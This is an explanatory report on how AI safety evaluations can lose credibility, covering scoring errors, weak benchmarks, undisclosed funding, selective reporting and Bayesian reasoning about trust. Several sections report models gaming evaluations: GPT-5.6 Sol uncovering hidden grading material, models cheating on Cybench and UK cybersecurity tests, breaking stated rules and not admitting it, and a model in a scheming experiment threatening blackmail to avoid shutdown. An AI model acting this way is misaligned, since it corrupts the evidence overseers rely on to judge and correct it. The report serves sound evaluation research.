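# Credibility shocks and public trust in AI safety evaluations

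## What a credibility shock is and why AI safety evidence is exposed to one

A credibility shock is the discovery of a flaw, a hidden interest or a manipulation that gives people reason to doubt evidence they had relied on. Psychology, medicine and economics have all had credibility shocks. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now publish a large body of evidence about whether their own models are safe to release, and governments, customers and journalists rely on it. Much of it comes from safety evaluations, which test whether a model has a dangerous ability, whether it behaves badly, or whether its safeguards hold. The companies then make public statements, or lab claims, about what a model can do and how safe it is, usually in a long technical document known as a system card or a risk report. These claims cannot be more reliable than the tests behind them.

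### From a threat to a release decision

An evaluation starts from a threat. For Claude Mythos 5.1, a large language model that the US company Anthropic released in September 2026, one threat in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so testers choose tasks that stand in for it. Anthropic used, among others, two long virology tasks that it had developed with three outside firms. In these tasks, the model has to work out how to acquire a dangerous pathogen from start to finish.

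A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so testers often repeat a task. In a separate test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic sampled eight attempts from each model. Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. A model with safeguards tends to refuse questions about weapons, which makes it look less capable than it is. Several of Anthropic's scores on weapons tasks therefore came from an earlier "helpful-only" version without those safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

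Graders turn the runs into a score, and the testers compare the score with a threshold. On the virology tasks, Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

Those two numbers did not settle the release, because the threshold that governs the decision describes in words what a dangerous model could do, and someone has to judge whether the scores, taken together, meet that description. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluator METR, found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic also asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed the threshold, treated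 it as though it had, and released it with protections that included real-time filters and access controls.

The developer ran most of these tests itself. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the company that test its models or review its claims, did some of the rest. METR examined how far the model could automate AI research, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA designs. Governments also take part, but with less authority than many readers would assume. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body, tests models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to hand one over. They cite a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their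 own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had already released that model without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. The press and the public learn of the results last, many of them through a headline.

### Why readers have to take the result on trust

Readers would struggle to check the virology scores. The helpful-only version of the model is not for sale, and the tasks and transcripts (the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test run) are often private.

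There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed test of how to acquire a pathogen is itself a hazard. Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Anthropic says it is confident in the RNA test because the sequences are unpublished. Other omissions protect the company. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) leaves out many measures of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, because Anthropic considers them sensitive.

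The Norwegian institute Simula reviewed the system card for the previous Mythos model. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of that model's strongest benchmark results, because they depended on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public version does not offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and rated Anthropic ahead of both on disclosing contamination.

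Private settings matter because small choices can change a score substantially. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) cites a Google DeepMind test of AI research ability on which the model scored about 0.15 with one attempt at each task and about 0.72 when the company recalculated the score with several. Either figure is defensible if the reader knows how many attempts it allowed. Stein-Perlman's larger complaint was that companies published results without explaining why those results implied safety. Anthropic's 2026 card partly addresses this by stating what score the company would consider notable on each automated biology test. It also lists the weaknesses that, in the company's view, kept the model below the next threshold, though readers still have to accept that the list is complete.

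The developer also benefits from a finding of low danger, which lets it sell a model sooner and with fewer restrictions. This incentive does not make any particular result wrong, and Anthropic published virology scores that counted against its own product. But an outsider who sees only the published results cannot tell whether less welcome ones exist. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

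### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust here means willingness to rely on someone's word without checking it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most influential definition in management research. It defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. Employees may be able to predict that a boss will always punish whoever brings bad news, but that doesn't make them more willing to bring it. People also cooperate with parties they distrust when a contract or a threat of punishment removes the risk.

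Trustworthiness belongs to the other side of the relationship. It is the competence, honesty and good will that would make the reliance justified. Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of earlier proposals to three judgements:

- **Competence** (their word is ability) covers skill in a particular domain. A company may be superb at building language models and mediocre at designing biology experiments.
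- **Integrity** means keeping to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable, which includes matching deeds to words.
- **Benevolence** is a wish to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit motive.

They argued that a perceived lack of any one of these can undermine trust, although each is a matter of degree. The last is a problem for a company that reports on a product it sells, even if its staff are able and honest.

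Mayer and colleagues described trust between two specific parties in a workplace, which differs from a newspaper reader's trust in an AI laboratory. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) examined a closer case. It starts from the premise that laypeople usually lack the knowledge to judge whether a scientific claim is true, so they judge whom to believe instead. In the study, 237 people read an invented blog post in which a scientist described his own research on a drug to improve mental performance. They then rated him on pairs of opposite adjectives, such as honest and dishonest. The ratings fell into the same three groups, competence, integrity and benevolence, and a second sample of 345 people fitted the pattern. Integrity and benevolence scores were more strongly correlated (0.63) than competence and benevolence scores (0.37),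 so readers could find the man able and still question his motives. The first sample was mostly female, with an average age of 25. Some later surveys, including *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, add openness as a fourth judgement.

None of these ratings show whether the expert deserves them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made this point for years, and it changes what companies and regulators should aim for. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, she observed that trust benefits the people who place it only if they place it well. Savers trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff and lost their money; parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed children to measles. Polls would record the savers as trusting and the parents as distrustful, but wouldn't show that both groups were wrong. She also noted in the lecture that trustworthiness is much harder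 to observe than trust, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. In a later talk she stated the goal: "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim" (O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*). Audits and similar checks are worthwhile when they make good conduct more likely and also give non-experts evidence they can use. By that standard, a 200-page system card that few people can interpret may improve the developer's conduct but still give the public little evidence it can use.

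### What counts as a credibility shock

A credibility shock occurs when people have relied on evidence and a discovery about how it was produced gives them good reason to doubt it. An honest mistake in a grading program would qualify, because the definition does not require bad intent.

Suppose a company called Harrow reports that its new model scored 0.30 on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons, where 0.80 would signal danger. Regulators accept the figure and Harrow releases the model. A year later, internal records show that the model had scored 0.30 with one attempt per task and 0.85 with ten. Harrow had published only the lower score. This discovery is a credibility shock, and because it reveals selective reporting, it damages trust in Harrow's integrity more than trust in its competence.

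If Harrow's model had instead scored 0.90, and the company had published the figure and held the model back, people might have been frightened and thought worse of AI in general, but they would have learned nothing that counts against the test. Safety evaluations are meant to find bad results like this. Anthropic's virology scores were a mild real example of one.

In another version, Harrow publishes 0.30 and states plainly that it allowed one attempt per task. An outside researcher objects that a real attacker would try many times. The critic may well be right, and the argument may last months, but this is ordinary scientific disagreement because everyone had the information needed to start it.

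The distinction is less clear in practice, as a 2025 dispute showed. It concerned "scheming" evaluations, which test whether a model secretly does things its users do not want. Researchers at the AI Security Institute criticised many of these evaluations for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, and Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covered the dispute. In one much-publicised experiment, a model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. Most coverage did not stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options. One of the researchers replied that they had stated this up front in their own account. To people who had read the paper, the later criticism was a disagreement about method, but people who knew only the headlines could reasonably have felt misled, even though journalists were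 responsible for the omission.

Finally, suppose an anonymous post alleges that Harrow deleted its worst runs, but a third-party evaluator checks the complete transcripts and finds none missing. The accusation was unfounded, so there was no credibility shock, even if trust in Harrow drops and stays down. Because the transcripts are private, nobody outside the company can distinguish this case from the one with the hidden 0.85 on the day of the post. This protects a dishonest developer from exposure and also leaves an honest one with no quick way to clear itself.

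### Borrowing evidence from other fields

No study appears to have measured public trust before and after a major scandal over an AI evaluation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November 2026 that recent incidents had damaged trust in AI, but the summary of its report gives no figures. The best available evidence comes from fields with longer records of failure, especially the replication crisis of the early twenty-first century, when researchers repeated published work in psychology, cancer biology and economics and many of the findings did not hold up. In the best-known project, a large team repeated 100 psychology studies and replicated the results of 36% of them, according to *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), which argues that AI governance should learn from these episodes.

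The comparison is limited because most of the psychologists were academics with careers at stake, whereas AI companies have a product to sell. Past scandals over corporate data are a closer match in that respect, and readers may judge a company's motives more harshly than a professor's from the start.

Another difference is how quickly AI models are replaced. The psychology project took three years, and a similar one in cancer biology took eight. Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and had released a successor by 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A correction that took as long as those projects would arrive after the model it concerned had been replaced several times, although the same flawed test might still be in use on the newest model.

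The difference with the least precedent is that the model being tested can distort the test. Psychology has a weak form of this problem, because volunteers sometimes guess what an experimenter wants, but research on cell cultures does not. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the AI Security Institute checked five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Anthropic lists among the limitations in its Risk Report that models may recognise they are being tested more often than it believes. A safety score can therefore mislead even when everyone who produced it was careful and honest, and research on human misconduct offers little evidence about how the public would react to that.

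## Identifying what kind of flaw has been found

The first thing to establish after a credibility shock is what went wrong, because that decides how far the doubt should spread. A slip in a formula spoils the numbers that passed through it. A habit of hiding bad results is more serious, since it casts doubt on everything the organisation has published, including results that nobody has questioned yet. Five questions sort most cases:

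- Honest error: did the calculation do what its authors said it did?
- Weak measurement: does the score track the thing that the test is named after?
- Hidden interest: who paid for the test, owned it or could see the answers, and did readers know?
- Selective reporting or manipulation: what else did the organisation run, and did the published score come from the model that people can use?
- Model cheating: did the model reach its score in the way the test intended?

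Since late 2024, there has been a well-documented case of each kind of flaw in AI evaluation. Several involve tests of general ability, but those scores also inform safety decisions, since a model too weak to do serious harm needs fewer safeguards.

### Honest error: METR's time horizons

METR summarises a model's ability at software work in one number, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon should succeed on about half of four-hour tasks, more often on shorter ones and less often on longer ones.

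The number comes from a fitted curve. METR has about 230 tasks, which take a person anything from one second to more than 20 hours, and each model usually tries each task eight times. METR then assumes that the model's success rate falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half. For each model, METR meant to choose the h and β that made the model's record of passes and failures most likely.

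Until 3 March 2026, METR's code subtracted a penalty based on β² from the measure of fit, which made every curve a little flatter than the data supported. Statisticians often add such penalties, a practice known as regularisation, to keep a curve from following noise, but METR concluded that it had no good reason to pull the slope towards zero here.

Flattening a curve can move the horizon a long way when most of the data lie to one side of the horizon. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 90% of two-hour tasks. A curve through that point with β = 1 falls to 50% at 18 hours. With β = 0.92, the curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at 21.8 hours, 21% longer. For a weak model that succeeds on 10% of two-hour tasks, the same flattening shortens the horizon from 13.3 minutes to 11.0. In METR's results, the penalty had likewise raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones,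 with less effect on those in between. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR corrected the figures and published the mistaken formula alongside the right one. It also looked for other problems, since one clear mistake makes people suspect more. The strongest model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours. METR refitted the results for this and other models with several other reasonable curves, some of which lowered recent models' horizons by as much as 35%. Choosing a different reasonable curve could therefore change the estimates more than the mistake had. The published margins of error were wider still, often a factor of two in each direction, because the result depends heavily on which tasks are in the set.

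The size of the change is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody made an error. The penalty was an error because METR's code did not match METR's description of it. It also made the newest models look more capable, and so potentially more dangerous, than the data supported, so anyone who wanted to play down the risk would have had no reason to add it deliberately.

### Weak measurement: benchmarks that miss their target

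A correct calculation can still mislead if the test measures something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the match between a test and what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. They narrowed down 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, and 29 specialists read those that remained.

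Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people want, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness". Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance. 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its target.

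Bean and colleagues examined in detail GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics word problems. They judged it generally valid as a test of school mathematics but were less comfortable with treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. Contamination had probably also raised scores over the years, since models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind.

The review covers academic conferences and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its percentages do not describe the private weapons tests in a system card. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

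Ten months later, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested for the problem by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checking whether tests with the same label ranked the models in the same order. Tests of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly did, but safety tests often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two tests with the same label was frequently close to zero or negative. In one analysis, whether tests used another language model to grade the answers was a better predictor of which ones agreed than their subject matter was. A company could therefore look good or bad on "bias" depending on which test it chose to report.

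BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a new commercial model. One of its questions states that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, so a developer could raise its BBQ score by improving a model's reasoning without reducing its bias. Another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, may have the opposite flaw. It has models predict people's incomes and marks them down for gaps between groups, so a model that knows more about real inequality may look more biased.

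Two tests can correlate weakly without either being bad, because "safety" may cover several different things. Two bias tests that disagree, for example, may each measure something real. In that case, the fault lies with whoever presents one of them as the model's bias score. Bean and colleagues responded to their findings with eight recommendations and a checklist for people who build benchmarks. Desai and colleagues released their data so that developers of a new test can compare it with the old ones.

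### Hidden interest: who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing the strongest AI models. The research group that built it announced it in November 2024 without telling readers that OpenAI had paid for it, even though the benchmark would help rank OpenAI's models. The group publicly named OpenAI as the funder only around the time the company announced its o3 model, and even then did not explain what OpenAI could see.

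Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the terms of its agreement with OpenAI after contributors and researchers raised concerns. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written consent to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received later. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement, although the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

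None of this shows that any FrontierMath score was wrong. OpenAI had the answers, but Epoch AI's account contains no evidence that it trained a model on them. The disclosure damaged trust because readers had assumed the test was independent of the companies it measured, and nobody had given them the chance to decide whether the sponsorship mattered. Readers can also predict the direction of any bias they suspect, because a company that sells AI gains from a high score in mathematics but would gain from a low one on a test of help with biological weapons.

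Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public. The 50 held-out problems can give outsiders stronger evidence than a promise. If OpenAI's models did much worse on them than on other problems of similar difficulty, that would suggest the company's access had affected its scores.

An interest disclosed from the start is a different kind of flaw from a hidden one. METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, opened with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said it understood the review to be a check for confidential material and had changed no conclusions because of it. It still warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block some conclusions. OpenAI had power over the report, but because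 METR disclosed this, readers could take it into account and nobody could later expose it as a secret.

### Selective reporting: the two versions of Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. Visitors to this website, also called Chatbot Arena, type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which the press and industry follow closely.

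The highly rated version was not the one that Meta had released. Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, pointed this out within days and called the results "fake", according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a model customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, in which the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it placed behind older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*.

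Meta denied a different charge, made in an unverified anonymous post, which alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of Meta's generative AI group, said this was "simply not true" and that Meta "would never do that". He thought users were seeing uneven quality because the services hosting the models had not finished setting them up. The denial may have been accurate, but it did not explain why Meta had advertised the rating of one model while releasing another.

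In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that, by LeCun's account, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole group. LeCun was well placed to hear about this, but he was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start his own AI company. He had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. Even so, his account fits what outsiders had found nine months earlier. He described the team choosing among real models and real tests, which is selective reporting. The more serious accusation, that Meta trained on the test questions, still rests on the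 anonymous post.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had also tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in a single month before the release. The site let a few large companies do this and publish only the scores they liked. Picking the highest score inflates the result even when every test is fair. If 27 versions are equally good and luck moves each rating with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points above the true value. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from picking the best is real, but a reader who sees only one score cannot tell how much. A company could use the same method on a test of dangerous abilities by publishing only the lowest score.

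Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had earlier questioned how rarely the site showed Cohere's model to voters. The paper discloses this. Its recommendations include a ban on withdrawing scores after submission and a public limit on private testing.

### Model cheating: GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes a model spoils the result of a sound, honestly reported test. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had seen from any public model tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In some attempts, the model uncovered hidden material that METR used to judge the answers.

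The resulting horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Counting an attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding the attempts avoided both assumptions but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

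METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluation came to depend partly on evidence from the developer.

METR also found the episode partly reassuring, because the model's misconduct was fairly obvious and OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents. This suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

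The following month, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results mentioned earlier on cheating in cybersecurity tests. The share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 across the five models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to cheat. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases.

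These are rates of attempted cheating, and an attempt inflates a published score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that AISI staff review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation they publish, and that to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated undetected in the results they report. Reviewers could still miss cheating that is well hidden. Asking the models is no substitute for this review, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also helped little, as The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left none for 87% of the cheating actions.

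### Why two audits of Cybench disagree

Cybench is a public set of hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string of text. Two audits of cheating on it produced figures more than a hundredfold apart. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported that models had solved a puzzle by cheating in at least 0.3% of their logs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of passes, and by 21 of the 22 models tested.

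Part of the gap comes from different denominators. Hamin and Edelman divided by all runs, including those where the model failed, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues divided only by passes. The 78 cheated passes that Kouremetis and colleagues found came from 506 runs, so their rate by CAISI's method is 15.4%, still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

The two audits also covered different models. CAISI searched old logs and found only four successful cases, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by o3. Those two models were among the newer and more capable ones in its collection, but most of the models in the later audit were more recent than both.

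The conditions differed too. Kouremetis and colleagues gave every model web search tools and, in the test that produced the 37.1%, did not forbid looking up the answer. They then repeated the test with a detailed list of forbidden actions and a warning that any of them would mean automatic failure. Cheated passes fell from 78 to 11, or 5.9% of passes and 2.2% of runs.

Finally, the later audit applied a looser standard of proof. CAISI had human reviewers confirm each case in which cheating had produced the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained signs of cheating, such as a web search for a particular puzzle, even if they had not confirmed that the model found a solution that way. They also say their numbers are higher because they included failed attempts, which CAISI also found to be much more common than successful ones. But including failed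 attempts affects only the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat (33.0%), so it cannot explain the share of passes. Neither audit shows how much of the gap each difference explains, but the 37.1% figure describes recent models with web access and no rule against using it, and would be a poor estimate for a more tightly controlled test.

A model can cheat even if nobody has told it the rules because, according to CAISI's *Background*, the validity of a measurement depends on whether the model went against the evaluator's intention. A model that copies a published solution shows that it can search the web, but the evaluator learns little about its ability to hack. Breaking an explicit rule reflects worse on the model's conduct, and in seven cases under the strictest instructions, a model referred to the rule and then cheated anyway.

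The audit also shows that excluding cheated passes can make a model look weaker than it is. With no rule against cheating, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 puzzles, only 8 of them cleanly. When the researchers told it to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly, so it could evidently have solved many of the puzzles whose answers it had looked up. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes to 9. Each model ran only once under each set of instructions, but both increases are larger than the shift of about four puzzles that the researchers estimate chance alone can cause.

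Readers of a system card usually cannot make this correction. Kouremetis and colleagues checked the documents of all seven developers in their study. Four had evaluated hacking ability, but none reported auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic reported a pass rate near 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6. In its documents for the next model, Opus 4.7, it removed cheated runs from its software engineering scores but did not apply the same check to its hacking tests.

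### Who is at fault, and which way the error runs

A case can change category as more facts come out. Meta first blamed the complaints about Llama 4 on early technical problems, which would have been an honest error. LMArena's statement and LeCun's interview made selective reporting the better description. Cases of model cheating can change category in the same way. Missing the cheating is a competence problem, but an evaluator who notices it and publishes the raw score without comment is reporting selectively.

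A flaw can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures. If it inflates a hacking score, the model looks too dangerous, and its developer may restrict it unnecessarily. The model looks safer than it is when the inflated score is for good behaviour, as can happen with BBQ. Correcting a score that really is inflated can also go too far, as it would have with Opus 4.8.

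| Kind of flaw | Competence or integrity? | Direction of the error | Other results that may share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Competence | Either way; METR's penalty raised strong models' horizons and lowered weak models' | Everything calculated with the same code or formula |
| Weak measurement | Competence of those who designed the test or read too much into it | Either way; BBQ can hide bias and DecodingTrust-Fair can exaggerate it | Every model's score on that test, whoever ran it |
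| Hidden interest | Integrity | Unknown, and possibly no error at all; any bias would probably favour the sponsor | Other work for the same sponsor or on the same undisclosed terms |
| Selective reporting or manipulation | Integrity | Towards whatever helps the publisher: high for useful abilities, low for dangers | Other results that the same organisation could choose whether to publish |
| Model cheating | Competence if the evaluator missed it; integrity if someone knew and kept quiet | Overstates ability if it counts as success; can understate it if it counts as failure | The same model's other scores, and other models' scores on tests with the same loophole |

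## Working out how far belief should fall, in this result and in others

Readers who know what went wrong with a test still have to decide how much to lower their confidence. They may keep relying on a result that has lost its value, or treat a spoiled test as proof that the model is dangerous. Careful readers can use probability theory to work out how far their belief should fall, and studies of past scandals show how much trust people have actually withdrawn.

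### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing any test results, that a new model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. This starting figure is called the prior. Safe models pass the safety test 95% of the time, and unsafe ones pass 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be unsafe and 20 of those would pass, along with 760 of the 800 safe ones. Since 20 of the 780 passing models would be unsafe, a pass lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to about 2.6%.

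Now suppose there is some chance, m, that the result would have been a pass whatever the truth. The developer might have kept rerunning the test until the model passed, or the grading program might have been broken. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(unsafe | pass) = 0.2 × [m + 0.10(1 − m)] / {0.2 × [m + 0.10(1 − m)] + 0.8 × [m + 0.95(1 − m)]}

| Chance m that a pass was guaranteed | Chance that the model is unsafe after a pass |
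|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 3.7% |
| 0.30 | 8.7% |
| 1 | 20% |

Even a slight suspicion has a noticeable effect, because unsafe models rarely pass a test without the flaw. When m is 0.05, 29 of the 200 unsafe models pass, 10 of them because of the flaw.

When m is 1, every model passes, so a pass carries no information and the reader's estimate returns to 20%, where it was before the test. It does not go higher, because a discredited pass is not the same as a failed test. Still, a regulator who would release a model with a 3% chance of being unsafe, but not one with a 20% chance, should now treat this one as untested.

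Discrediting the test also widens the gap again between readers who started with different priors. Someone who began at 50% would have come down to 9.5% after a pass on a sound test, fairly close to the first reader's 2.6%. Once the test is discredited, they are back at 50% and 20%.

Two kinds of discovery can raise the estimated chance that the model is unsafe above the prior. One is a hidden failure, such as the 0.85 in Harrow's internal records. If the hidden run was a fair test with the error rates given above, the reader should replace the pass with a fail, which raises the chance to 82%.

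The other is evidence about motive. In the table, a guaranteed pass is equally likely for safe and unsafe models. This is reasonable for a slip in a formula, but a developer who suspects that a model is unsafe has more reason to rig its test. If developers were twice as likely to rig the test of an unsafe model, proof of rigging would raise the estimated chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 33%.

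### From one lab to the others

A proven case of manipulation at one lab is also evidence about how common manipulation is elsewhere. Suppose a reader guesses that labs manipulate 5% of their safety results but is unsure of that rate. A standard way to express this is a Beta(1,19) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and treats the reader's background knowledge as equivalent to having seen 20 results, one of them manipulated.

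Each new check adds one to the tally, so after one proven case the estimate of the suspected rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double what it was. With this figure as m in Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is unsafe despite passing its test at a lab nobody has accused rises from 3.7% to 4.6%. Confidence in uninvolved labs should therefore fall too, but in this example it falls by about one percentage point, compared with 16 for the lab with the rigged test.

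Getting back to 5% takes 19 clean checks, since 2 manipulated results out of 40 is 5%. The number of checks depends only on the starting rate. A reader with much firmer knowledge, equivalent to 10 manipulated results and 190 clean ones, would move only from 5% to 5.5% after the scandal, but would also need 19 clean checks to return. A reader who had thought manipulation happened 1% of the time would need 99, so one bad case takes more clean checks to offset in a field that people believed was more honest.

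The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993), who studied how the public judges risks such as nuclear power, found that people lose trust faster than they gain it. He attributed this partly to people noticing trouble more easily than its absence and giving it more weight. But the reader in the example has no such bias and still needs 19 pieces of good news to offset one piece of bad. A fast fall and a slow recovery therefore don't by themselves show that the public is overreacting. One would also need to know how common people thought misconduct was before the news.

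*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested Slovic's asymmetry in two surveys, one about the nuclear power industry and one about the food supply. It found evidence that people's initial trust had an effect, as did whether the news was good or bad.

The 19-check figure rests on assumptions that favour a quick recovery or a wide spread of doubt:

- **All labs share one rate of manipulation.** If they had nothing in common, a case at one would leave the estimate for the others at 5%. Real labs fall somewhere in between, since they compete in the same market but have different managers and rules.
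- **Checks always detect manipulation.** If they caught only half of it, the reader would need about 40 clean checks.
- **The scandal came from a single check.** If investigators examined 20 results and found one manipulated, the estimate should stay at 5%. The public usually hears about the one and not about the other 19.

### How an old scandal can lower present standards

So far we have assumed that the rate of manipulation is fixed and readers try to estimate it. But labs and evaluators may behave differently once nobody believes them. The economist Tirole modelled how a group's past conduct affects the incentives of its present members in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). His 1993 working paper of the same title sets out the steps.

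In the model, a client meets a new supplier in each period and offers either an important job or a minor one. Compared with the minor job, the important one leaves the client better off if the supplier is honest and worse off if the supplier cheats. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who weigh the immediate gain from cheating against the damage to their reputation. The client may have heard that a supplier has cheated before, but this information is patchy, and the client cannot tell how long the supplier has been in business. The client therefore relies on the group's reputation.

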